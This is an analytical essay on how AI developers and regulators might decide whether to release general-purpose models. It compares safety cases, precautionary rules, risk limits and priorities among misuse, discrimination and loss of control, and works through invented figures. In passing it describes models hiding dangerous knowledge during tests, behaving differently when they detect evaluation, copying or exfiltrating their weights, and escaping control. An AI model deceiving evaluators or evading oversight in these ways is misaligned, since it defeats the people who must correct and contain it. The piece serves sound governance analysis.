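For the training layer, OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the data, and AI agents to find and repair exercises that a model could pass by cheating. Staff should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For containment, they should secure the isolated environments in which models run and the research systems that host them, continually attack these defences to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, they should set a deadline for acknowledging each high-priority alert, after which the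 run pauses automatically if nobody has responded.

A member of another team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and each can veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. If staff later discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

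The dissenting report is a sensible addition because a team that has spent months on a training run will find it hard to imagine how its own argument might fail. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case and promise public reports after serious incidents, but only people who work for OpenAI can veto a run. Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice when it published them.

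OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A reactor designer can rely on decades of data about valves and pumps, while a developer who trains a larger model may find that it behaves quite differently from the one tested last year.

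David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants anyway, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's concession may mean that regulators should expect less of AI developers, or that the developers are not yet ready to build systems this dangerous. The proof-first rule requires the second reading, because it makes developers responsible for producing the evidence, however difficult that is.

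### One safety case for several risks

OpenAI's guidelines mainly concern misaligned models. A safety case for release would also have to cover criminals who misuse the model and employers who use it in ways that discriminate. Its overall claim is that every serious risk is acceptable, which is true only if the claim about each risk is true. If a developer is 95% confident in each of three independent claims, it can be only about 86% confident that all three are true. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 98.3% confidence in each.

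The claims are rarely independent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* works through a case covering both help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. A deceptive model might hide its knowledge of pathogens during tests, so doubt about its honesty also weakens the evidence from tests about weapons. If the developer wrote a separate case for each hazard, both could look convincing because each relied on the other being sound.

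A safeguard against one risk can also make another worse. Monitoring users more closely reduces misuse, but a filter that flags certain dialects or religious terms more often could treat some groups worse. A developer that writes a single case covering all the risks has to show that the same set of safeguards keeps them all acceptable at once.

For the same reason, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", since decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's guidelines could run into this problem if its staff treated approval to train a model as approval to release it, because a model can be safe to train in isolation but still unsafe to give to the public.

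### Absolute prohibitions

Some people want to ban certain systems or uses altogether. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as risks for governments to manage. Such a ban goes further than the proof-first rule because no safety case can lift it.

The most prominent example is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it at the launch. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, ten Nobel laureates, and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland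 and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

The call leaves governments to choose the red lines. Its organisers suggest examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. A ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons would not settle whether a company may release a general-purpose model, but a ban on systems that can copy themselves might. Someone would have to test whether a given model could do so, and the ban would need a rule for what happens if the results are inconclusive.

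A second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, comes closer to the proof-first rule. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published it in October 2025, and Hinton and Bengio signed it too. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Those who want to build such a system would have to persuade scientists in general, not only a regulator, that it can be done safely.

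In the philosopher Martin Peterson's formal version of absolute prohibition, the decision-maker rules out any option with a chance above zero of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. Taken literally, this would rule out every option, because almost anything has some tiny chance of leading to disaster. Most defenders of precaution therefore ignore threats below a minimum level of plausibility, but people who disagree about how plausible extinction is will disagree about whether it reaches that level.

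### Whether precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option carries risks, including regulation and doing nothing. A government that keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe protects people from side effects but leaves patients without treatment for the disease. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they focus on only some of the risks.

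The argument applies to AI. Suppose a developer withholds a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Criminals with an older model may find the same flaws before the hospitals do. A critic may ask why the developer should have to prove that release is safe but not that withholding is safe, when it probably couldn't prove either.

One reply is the philosopher Daniel Steel's consistency test, which bars a regulator from adopting a precaution if the same version of the principle, with the same standards of harm and evidence, would also rule out that precaution. If a delay threatens a few thousand people and a release might threaten millions, a principle that applies only to threats against millions rules out the release but not the delay. Sunstein also accepts a limited principle against catastrophes, so he and Steel disagree less than it first appears.

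This reply fails when both releasing and withholding could end in catastrophe. For example, a withheld model might have been the best defence against an engineered epidemic. Precaution then favours neither option, and the developer has to compare the two dangers as well as it can. But the critic needs evidence that withholding is dangerous, just as the developer needs evidence that release is safe, and a general remark that AI might someday prevent a disaster is not enough.

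### Whether anyone can prove a general system safe

A general-purpose model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and testers can try only a small sample. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

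OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, so people also need ways to detect when it crosses a boundary and to intervene. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and asked why AI should face a different standard. The comparison supports withholding a system with a known fault. It is less useful when nobody has found a fault, because engineers can test brakes more thoroughly than they can test an AI model.

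Supporters of the proof-first rule can answer that they aren't asking for certainty about every use. A developer can narrow what it has to show by limiting who has access, what the model may do and for how long. It can also add a margin of safety. Toxicologists usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 before applying it to people, because the comparison is uncertain. An AI developer could similarly require safeguards well before a model reaches a worrying level of ability.

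These replies show that the proof-first rule need not ban every general-purpose system, but they also make it less distinct from the other rules. If a regulator accepts a margin chosen by judgement and a limit on residual risk, the rule begins to look like separate limits with a stricter standard of evidence. The burden of proof still matters when the evidence is poor, because a company then has to wait.

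### What people lose while they wait

Making a safety case takes time, even when it succeeds. In the earlier example of a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, a three-month delay leads to about 2,500 deaths, and a supporter of precaution should admit this. If the feared catastrophe would kill ten million people, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points.

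Whether it does depends on what happens during those three months. A developer might repair its monitoring, or testers might find a dangerous ability they had missed. If everyone just waits, the risk at release is unchanged and the patients have lost three months for nothing. A proof-first rule is therefore much easier to defend when it specifies the missing evidence and someone is working to obtain it. The developer can also reduce the loss by giving the model to medical researchers first, if it can make a safety case for that narrower group.

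A developer that waits alone may also lose its customers to one that does not. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety but does not promise to wait for one itself. OpenAI has instead proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. Each developer would then know that its rivals faced the same burden of proof, but the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

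## Whether discrimination, misuse or loss of control should come first

None of the four rules ranks one kind of harm above another. If each listed risk has its own limit, any of them can stop a release, and if the risks are added into a single total, a developer can offset more discrimination with fewer cyberattacks. Some people would address certain harms before considering any others, but they disagree about which. Someone who fears extinction may want to address loss of control first, while someone who defends civil rights may think that no gain in safety or convenience can excuse discrimination.

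### Strict priority and a milder version

John Rawls, whose conditions for maximin Gardiner adapted, ranked principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Equal basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote, come first, followed by fair equality of opportunity and then the rule that economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off. Under this ranking, a government may not take away some people's votes, however much richer that would make everyone.

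Under strict priority, a developer compares its options on the top-ranked harm and considers the next harm only to break a tie. Rawls called this a "lexical" order because dictionaries sort words the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, and later letters matter only when the first letters are the same.

Suppose a developer gives loss of control strict priority and has to choose between two versions of a model. Version A has a 10 in a million chance of escaping control, and employers who use it would unfairly reject 50,000 applicants. Version B has an 11 in a million chance of escaping control, and employers who use it would unfairly reject nobody. The developer would have to choose version A. It would consider the applicants only if the two chances were exactly equal, and estimates like these almost never are.

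Rawls recognised that in a strict order of principles, the higher ones must make definite demands that a society can fully meet, or the lower ones never come into play. He thought such an order could be only an approximation that holds under favourable conditions. A society can fully meet a demand to give every adult a vote, but nobody can reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system to exactly zero, so a strict order that required this first would never get to discrimination or misuse.

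A milder form of this rule only requires the developer to bring the higher-ranked harm under a limit before considering the next one. If the limit for loss of control is 20 in a million, both versions pass and the developer selects version B. This resembles the separate-limits rule, but the developer also uses the ranking to choose between options that pass and to decide which limit to relax if no option meets them all.

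Rawls himself ranks fair opportunity above economic gain, so his order clearly rules out using an employer's savings to justify a hiring model that discriminates. The order is much less useful for comparing discrimination with epidemics, because Rawls was writing about how to arrange a society's main institutions, not how to weigh small chances of disaster.

### Why safety frameworks leave discrimination out

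The companies' safety frameworks mostly leave out discrimination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A biased hiring model only partly fits its criteria.

| The Forum's criterion | A hiring model that marks down disabled applicants |
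|---|---|
| The model creates more risk than existing tools do | Unclear; employers also discriminate without AI, but one model can repeat the same bias at hundreds of firms |
| The effects on public safety and security could be severe and widespread | Widespread, but a lost job is not usually a matter of public safety |
| There is a credible route to extreme harm | The route to harm is well established; whether the harm is extreme is open to argument |
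| The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible | Mostly not; it builds up over months, and the employer can correct the model |

The Forum finds emerging agreement that these frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. It adds that many developers have broader policies for other risks, so a company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still be working on it elsewhere.

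The best argument for this division is that people can usually correct a biased hiring model, but not the release of a pathogen. A special procedure that can halt an AI system's release makes sense for harms that leave no time to react.

Discrimination also depends on how people use a model. One customer might use it to rank job applicants and another to correct spelling. The employer chooses the hiring criteria and sees who gets hired, while the developer usually doesn't see the criteria or the results. Most countries also have laws against discrimination in employment, housing and credit, and a rejected applicant can sue under them, whereas no lawsuit could adequately compensate the victims of an epidemic.

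The Forum also argues that countries generally recognise extreme risks, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI risks. Discrimination is an example. India reserves university places for disadvantaged castes, while the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against considering race in university admissions. A company setting one worldwide limit on unequal treatment would have to choose between such positions, but it faces no such choice when it blocks instructions for making nerve gas.

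### The case for treating discrimination as intolerable

Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reject this narrow scope in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with companies, academics and campaigners, they extended it to harms that build up as people adopt AI in important services. They argue that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from present hazards and lets the industry avoid responsibility for large-scale discrimination.

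Discrimination meets one of the Forum's criteria more easily than loss of control does, because how a biased model can cause harm is already known. Raman and colleagues cite evidence that biased models have led to wrongful arrests, erroneous prison sentences and inadequate healthcare. A single widely used model could affect millions of people. If it unfairly rejected 1% of 200 million loan applications, two million applications would fail.

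Some of this harm is also irreversible, since a prisoner cannot get back the years that a biased risk score added to a sentence.

The other argument concerns rights. A hospital must not refuse to employ disabled doctors to save money and treat more patients, because the doctors have a right to equal treatment that the benefits to patients don't override. If discrimination by an AI system violates the same right, a developer can't justify it by pointing to the model's benefits or its good results on biological risk. Discrimination would then need its own limit, even if an epidemic would be worse.

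Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for eight categories of intolerable risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. Some of their thresholds for the harms discussed in this section are given below.

| Category | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack |
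| Cyberattacks | The model can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or makes attacks effective against targets they had not reached before |
| Model autonomy | The model can copy itself or escape with its own weights, or it substantially accelerates AI research |
| Discrimination | The model's bias exceeds acceptable industry standards on fairness measures and produces a substantial disparity in outcomes or effectiveness |

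They also recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between demographic groups, since small biases can compound over time. They suggest that a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity, provided that the auditors also check combinations of characteristics such as race and sex. The range is slightly inconsistent, because a ratio of 1.22 fails but becomes 0.82 and passes if the auditor swaps the two groups.

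The reference to "acceptable industry standards" is a bigger problem, because if every company's model is equally biased, a model could meet the industry's standard and still do a great deal of harm. The threshold also requires both bias in tests and a disparity in outcomes, and a developer can't observe outcomes before anyone has used the model. The threshold therefore works better as a reason to withdraw a system from a particular use than as a condition for releasing it.

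Raman and colleagues do not want every breach of a threshold to stop a release, and some breaches may only trigger stronger risk management. They also hope that others will add explicit tolerances and likelihoods to the thresholds. But they have shown that a threshold for discrimination can be at least as specific as OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm.

### How people test for discrimination

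The usual test for discrimination compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets the job, loan or interview. Under a guideline adopted in 1978, American federal agencies generally treat a selection rate less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact".

Suppose a model ranks 500 men and 500 women for a job, and the employer interviews 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 60% for men and 42% for women. Dividing 42 by 60 gives 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold, so the model fails. It would have passed if the employer had interviewed at least 240 women.

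An employer whose model fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. The employer can argue that the model measures something necessary for the job, and a court may then ask whether a less harmful method would have worked as well. If 50% of one group and 30% of another hold a licence that the job requires, a model that selects exactly the licence-holders makes no mistakes, but its ratio is 0.60 (30% divided by 50%). The ratio is therefore not a direct measure of unfairness.

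A model can also pass while treating some people badly. In this example the employer considers 100 people in each group.

| Group | Interviewed | Compared with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 | 1.00 |
| White women | 60 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 60 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 40 | 0.67 |

The model selects 50% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of 0.83. It also selects 50% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants. It passes on sex and race separately, but the ratio for Black women is only 0.67. This is why the Berkeley researchers insist on checking combinations of characteristics.

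Group size also matters. If each group has only five applicants, one extra interview can turn a fail into a pass. With 100,000 women and a ratio of 0.83, the model passes even though 10,000 fewer women get interviews than would have at the men's rate. The American guidelines allow for this by treating differences too small to fail the test as adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant.

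The 1978 guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic origin, but not disability. An employer would also struggle to calculate the ratio for disabled applicants, because many do not disclose a disability. The model that marks down people with gaps in their work history could therefore pass every comparison the guidelines require, even if it disadvantages disabled applicants.

Before release, a developer can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or only in an unexplained gap in employment, and compare the scores. This can reveal a bias before it harms any applicant. But an employer may later use different instructions or data, so the developer's test can't replace checks on the finished hiring tool.

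### Laws that have not yet taken effect

The argument that other laws already deal with discrimination depends on those laws working. The EU's AI Act bans a few discriminatory uses, including some kinds of social scoring and the use of biometric data to infer a person's race. It classes many systems for hiring, credit and education as "high-risk", so providers must examine their data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. The Act's separate powers over general-purpose models do not replace these duties.

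The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the timetable. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, reports that talks broke down but that the EU's Council and Parliament later agreed, on 7 May 2026, to move the duties to 2027.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its legislature postponed the start from February to the end of June 2026, and in the spring of 2026 lawmakers were considering a narrower replacement. In early 2026, no one could rely on the 2024 law to catch a biased hiring tool because its duties had not yet begun.

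Older discrimination laws still apply when a model makes the decision. In the United States, for example, a rejected job applicant can sue the employer under the Civil Rights Act. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, and most discrimination by AI is of this kind. The applicant may therefore have to sue without a federal agency's help, and first has to discover that a model was involved.

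This weakens the case for leaving discrimination to other law, but doesn't defeat it. If enforcement is poor, a government could enforce the existing law better or bring the new duties into force. Adding discrimination to a company's safety framework would be second best, since the company would again be judging itself.

### What 272 experts expected

One way to decide which harm should come first is to ask experts which is worst. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

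The survey covered 24 risks. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so 84 people could rate weapons and cyberattacks, 100 could rate discrimination, and 125 could rate AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts also judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, and chose the three risks that worried them most.

To assess severity, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, asked the experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. The experts divided 100 points among five levels, once assuming that governments and companies continue as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Each level was defined for ten areas of harm, including these three.

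| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
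| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

Loss of control most closely matches the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and cyberattack that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
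|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | At most 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Discrimination | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for the panel's average. The bounds for discrimination follow from the overall results. Discrimination was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, so it scored at most 3.44, the lowest score in that group. With pragmatic efforts, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and discrimination was not among the five that stayed above 10%, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%.

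These numbers are remarkably high. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and experts may be especially worried about their own subject. Forecasters with good records have tended to give much lower chances of extreme outcomes than subject experts have.

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole field might be wrong. The 17% for misalignment lies within the interval for weapons and cyberattacks, and the groups of experts who rated the two risks were partly different, so the survey provides little basis for ranking misuse above loss of control.

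### Why severity does not settle priority

The severity scale contains a judgement about how the harms compare. It puts clear or systemic discrimination on the same level as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million, and apartheid-like conditions on the same level as a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Someone who thinks discrimination violates a right would reject these equivalences. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and say that developing better ones would need a separate study.

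The experts could also reach the catastrophic level in very different ways, because they were supposed to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. For weapons and cyberattacks, one expert might have imagined an epidemic that kills two million people and another a long series of thefts that cost $100 billion. A developer would want to treat these two catastrophes differently. The $500 billion estimate of annual cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues used is already five times the cost of those thefts, although it excludes AI.

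Discrimination raises a similar question, because the experts had no clear instruction on whether to add up losses over the five years. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the economic cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic measures. A $20 billion loss falls into a gap in the scale between severe and catastrophic, while the five-year total of $100 billion counts as catastrophic.

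The average severity scores are even less suitable for ranking. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they come from multiplying each severity level's number by its probability and adding the results. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5). Yet the first might kill 50 people, while the second has an even chance of killing more than a million. The score therefore doesn't measure expected harm, and the small differences between the top-ranked risks mean very little.

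A release decision also concerns one model, whereas the survey covers all AI. A company might find that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of biological weapons but will be used to screen millions of job applicants as soon as it is released. Discrimination would then deserve most of the company's attention, even if it came last in the survey.

The survey did not cover which measures would work or what resources they would take. If a developer can remove most of a hiring model's bias in a week, it should do so before starting a two-year project on a more severe risk. Severity scores also don't show whether a benefit may compensate for a harm, which is the main concern of supporters of strict priority. Stealing $100 from someone is a minor harm, but most people think it is wrong even if the thief gives $200 to somebody else.

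One panellist described a medical example in which unequal treatment, safety and marginal risk overlap. Doctors estimate kidney function with a statistical formula, and some versions overestimated it for some groups of patients, who were then less likely to receive transplants. The panellist suggested that this might cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, in which case removing the formula could leave them no better off.

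The panel gave some support to people who want developers to take responsibility for discrimination. The experts rated general-purpose AI developers as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, though they did not all agree. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and warned that manufacturers who had to answer for every stabbing would make only blunt knives. Another pointed out that many firms simply switch on their cloud provider's bias detection and trust it to work, which leaves the provider with much of the responsibility.

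### The case for putting human control first

The strongest reason to rank loss of control highest is that people need control of a system to correct its other problems. If operators can still change a model or shut it down, they can fix its bias in hiring and cut off a criminal who is using it. Without that ability, they can't stop the bias or the misuse. Solving discrimination first doesn't offer similar protection, because a perfectly fair system could still escape human control.

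Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task if it can succeed only by working around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

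Ranking control above finishing a task is easier to accept than ranking it above fairness. If a model can't finish a spreadsheet because it lacks permission to open a file, the user loses an afternoon. The code also covers only how a model should behave, so it doesn't tell the company when to release one. Microsoft could train every model to put control first and still have to decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control was low enough for release.

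The argument from correction is further limited because it applies to any irreversible harm. An engineered epidemic could kill millions even if every AI system remained fully under control. The argument therefore supports putting irreversible catastrophes first, whether they come from misuse or loss of control. It gives less priority to contained failures of control like those of summer 2026, since people were able to stop the agents.

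It also assumes that the people in control want to correct the harm. One expert in the Delphi survey noted that some governments already use AI to discriminate deliberately, citing China's treatment of the Uyghurs. A system that reliably obeys such a government is more dangerous to the minority it targets than one that sometimes fails. Human control protects people from discrimination only if they, or someone acting for them, have a say in how the system is used.

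### When a tiny risk outweighs any injustice

Giving strict priority to preventing loss of control has consequences that few people would accept. Suppose a developer's monitoring filter wrongly locks out 300,000 people because it misclassifies their dialect as an attempt to evade the rules. Removing the filter would raise the chance of losing control from 10 in a billion to 11 in a billion. Under strict priority, the developer would have to keep the filter, even if it locked out 300 million people.

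The summed-harm rule can also let a remote catastrophe dominate, but unlike strict priority, it lets the developer compare the extra risk with the harm to the 300,000 users.

Putting discrimination first leads to equally strange results. A developer would have to withhold a model that could stop an epidemic because its hiring recommendations had a selection ratio of 0.79, even if it planned to block all use in hiring. Strict priority has this problem whichever harm comes first, because each harm comes in degrees and the developer can never be certain of eliminating it.

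The milder version avoids most of this. If the limit on the risk of loss of control is one in a million, the developer can remove the faulty filter, because the risk is far below the limit with or without it. However, a model at 0.9 in a million passes and one at 1.1 in a million fails, though no existing test could tell them apart.

A developer deciding whether to release a system often doesn't need to rank discrimination, misuse and loss of control, because it can usually meet the limits on all three by withholding the system or blocking the function that causes the problem. If a model is safe except in hiring, the developer can release it with hiring requests blocked. A ranking is needed mainly when a safeguard against one harm causes another. For example, a company that vets users of a powerful biology model might reject nearly everyone from certain countries. It should first look for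 a better check, such as verifying each applicant's laboratory. If none works, it has to choose between excluding people because of where they come from and accepting a higher risk of an epidemic. The possible deaths are then a good reason to give misuse priority, but only if the company has evidence that the exclusion lowers the risk.

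## One system judged under each rule

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose model and can offer it to the public, limit it to vetted users, or keep it for its own staff. The figures in this case are invented and much neater than real estimates would be.

| Invented figures, per year | Public release | Vetted access | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misuse catastrophe | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
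| Chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Deaths in each catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful job rejections | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio in hiring | 0.76 | 0.85 | None |
| Lives saved by using the model | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Narrower access sharply reduces misuse because fewer criminals can reach the model. It reduces loss of control much less, since the company's staff run the model as an agent under all three options. Some vetted users are employers who use it to rank job applicants, but the company doesn't use it for its own hiring.

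The rules give different results for this model. Where a rule allows several options, the table shows the result if the company chooses the widest access.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A separate limit of 0.1% for each kind of catastrophe | Public release |
| The same limits, plus a minimum selection-rate ratio of 0.8 | Vetted access |
| A joint limit of 0.1% on the two chances added together | Vetted access |
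| The same joint limit, counting only risk that rivals' systems don't already cause | Public release |
| Net benefit, counting only lives | Public release |
| Net benefit, with each wrongful rejection worth between 1/20,000 and about 1/2,300 of a life | Vetted access |
| Proof-first, with a limit of 0.1% on the combined chance | Internal use only |
| Strict priority for any one of the three harms | Internal use only |
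| A limit of 0.045% on loss of control, then net benefit | Vetted access |
| Maximin | No result |

### Separate and joint limits

Public release meets both separate limits, because 0.08% and 0.05% are each below 0.1%. It fails if the company adds the four-fifths guideline as a third limit, because the system's selection-rate ratio is 0.76, below 0.8. Public release would pass again if the company blocked hiring requests.

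Public release fails the joint limit of 0.1%, because the chances of the two catastrophes add up to 0.13%. Blocking the system's use in hiring would not help. The chances add up to 0.06% for vetted access and 0.035% for internal use, so both pass. Because each catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, this joint limit is the same as the summed-harm rule with a limit of one expected death a year.

A joint limit gives the company credit for reducing either risk. If it stopped public users from running the model as an agent for long periods, and this cut the chance of losing control to 0.02%, the total would fall to 0.1% and public release would pass. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar principle that risk managers call "globally at least equivalent", which lets them accept a risk if they have achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The paper leaves open whether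 one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If the company let a reduction in any harm offset any other harm, it could make up for its failing hiring ratio by preventing more cyberattacks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both individual and joint limits when analysts leave minor accident sequences out of a reactor's risk assessment. Each omitted sequence should contribute less than 1% of the estimated frequency of core damage from that hazard, and all of them together less than 5%. If the total is too high, the analysts have to tighten the individual limit. The joint limit takes precedence because analysts could otherwise split one sequence into pieces small enough to ignore. An AI regulator that copied this approach would reject public release at 0.13%.

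A safety margin can also change the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that, under the EU's code of practice, companies should include a margin to cover weaknesses in testing, later improvements in a model's abilities and ways around its safeguards, but they often leave it out. Suppose the company requires every estimate to be at most half the limit. Public release then fails the separate limits, because its misuse risk of 0.08% is above 0.05%. Under the joint limit, vetted access fails as well, at 0.06%, and only internal use passes.

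### Subtracting what rivals already do

If the company withheld its model, criminals might use rivals' systems instead. Suppose 0.06 percentage points of the 0.08% misuse risk would remain for this reason. Public release then adds 0.02 points of misuse risk and 0.05 points of loss-of-control risk. The total added risk of 0.07% meets the joint limit, although the danger to the public has not fallen.

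The company can subtract part of the misuse risk because an attacker who can use a rival's model may not need this one. It has less reason to subtract any loss-of-control risk, since a rival's model staying under control would not stop this one from escaping.

The company also needs to subtract the benefits that rivals' systems would have provided anyway. If those systems would have saved 3 of the 4 people, public release saves 0.3 lives a year on balance, not 3.3. The company would have to make the same correction for vetted access and internal use before comparing the three options.

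Access to a dangerous model might reduce the number of catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage in which xAI considers giving trusted parties access to a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use, if the model would help defenders more than attackers. In the invented case, the 2.5 lives saved under vetted access would have to include any lives that such defenders saved.

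### The value of a wrongful rejection

To apply the net-benefit rule, the company subtracts expected deaths from lives saved.

| Lives per year | Public release | Vetted access | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by using the model | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths from catastrophes | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Net lives saved | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.15 |

Public release wins by 0.8 lives, but this ignores the rejected applicants. Let w be the value of avoiding one wrongful rejection, as a fraction of a life. Public release then scores 2.7 − 20,000w and vetted access scores 1.9 − 4,000w. The two are equal when

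0.8 = 16,000w, so w = 1/20,000.

If a rejection counts for more than this, vetted access is better. If it counts for more than about 1/2,300 of a life, internal use is better still, because 4,000 rejections then outweigh the 1.75 extra lives that vetted access saves.

Britain's safety regulator once valued preventing a death at £1.65 million. At that value, 1/20,000 of a life is about £80 and 1/2,300 is about £720. Many people who wrongly miss out on a job lose more than £720 in wages, so a company that used this valuation would probably keep the model internal. The company should count only the rejections that the model adds, though, since some employers would have turned the same people down without it.

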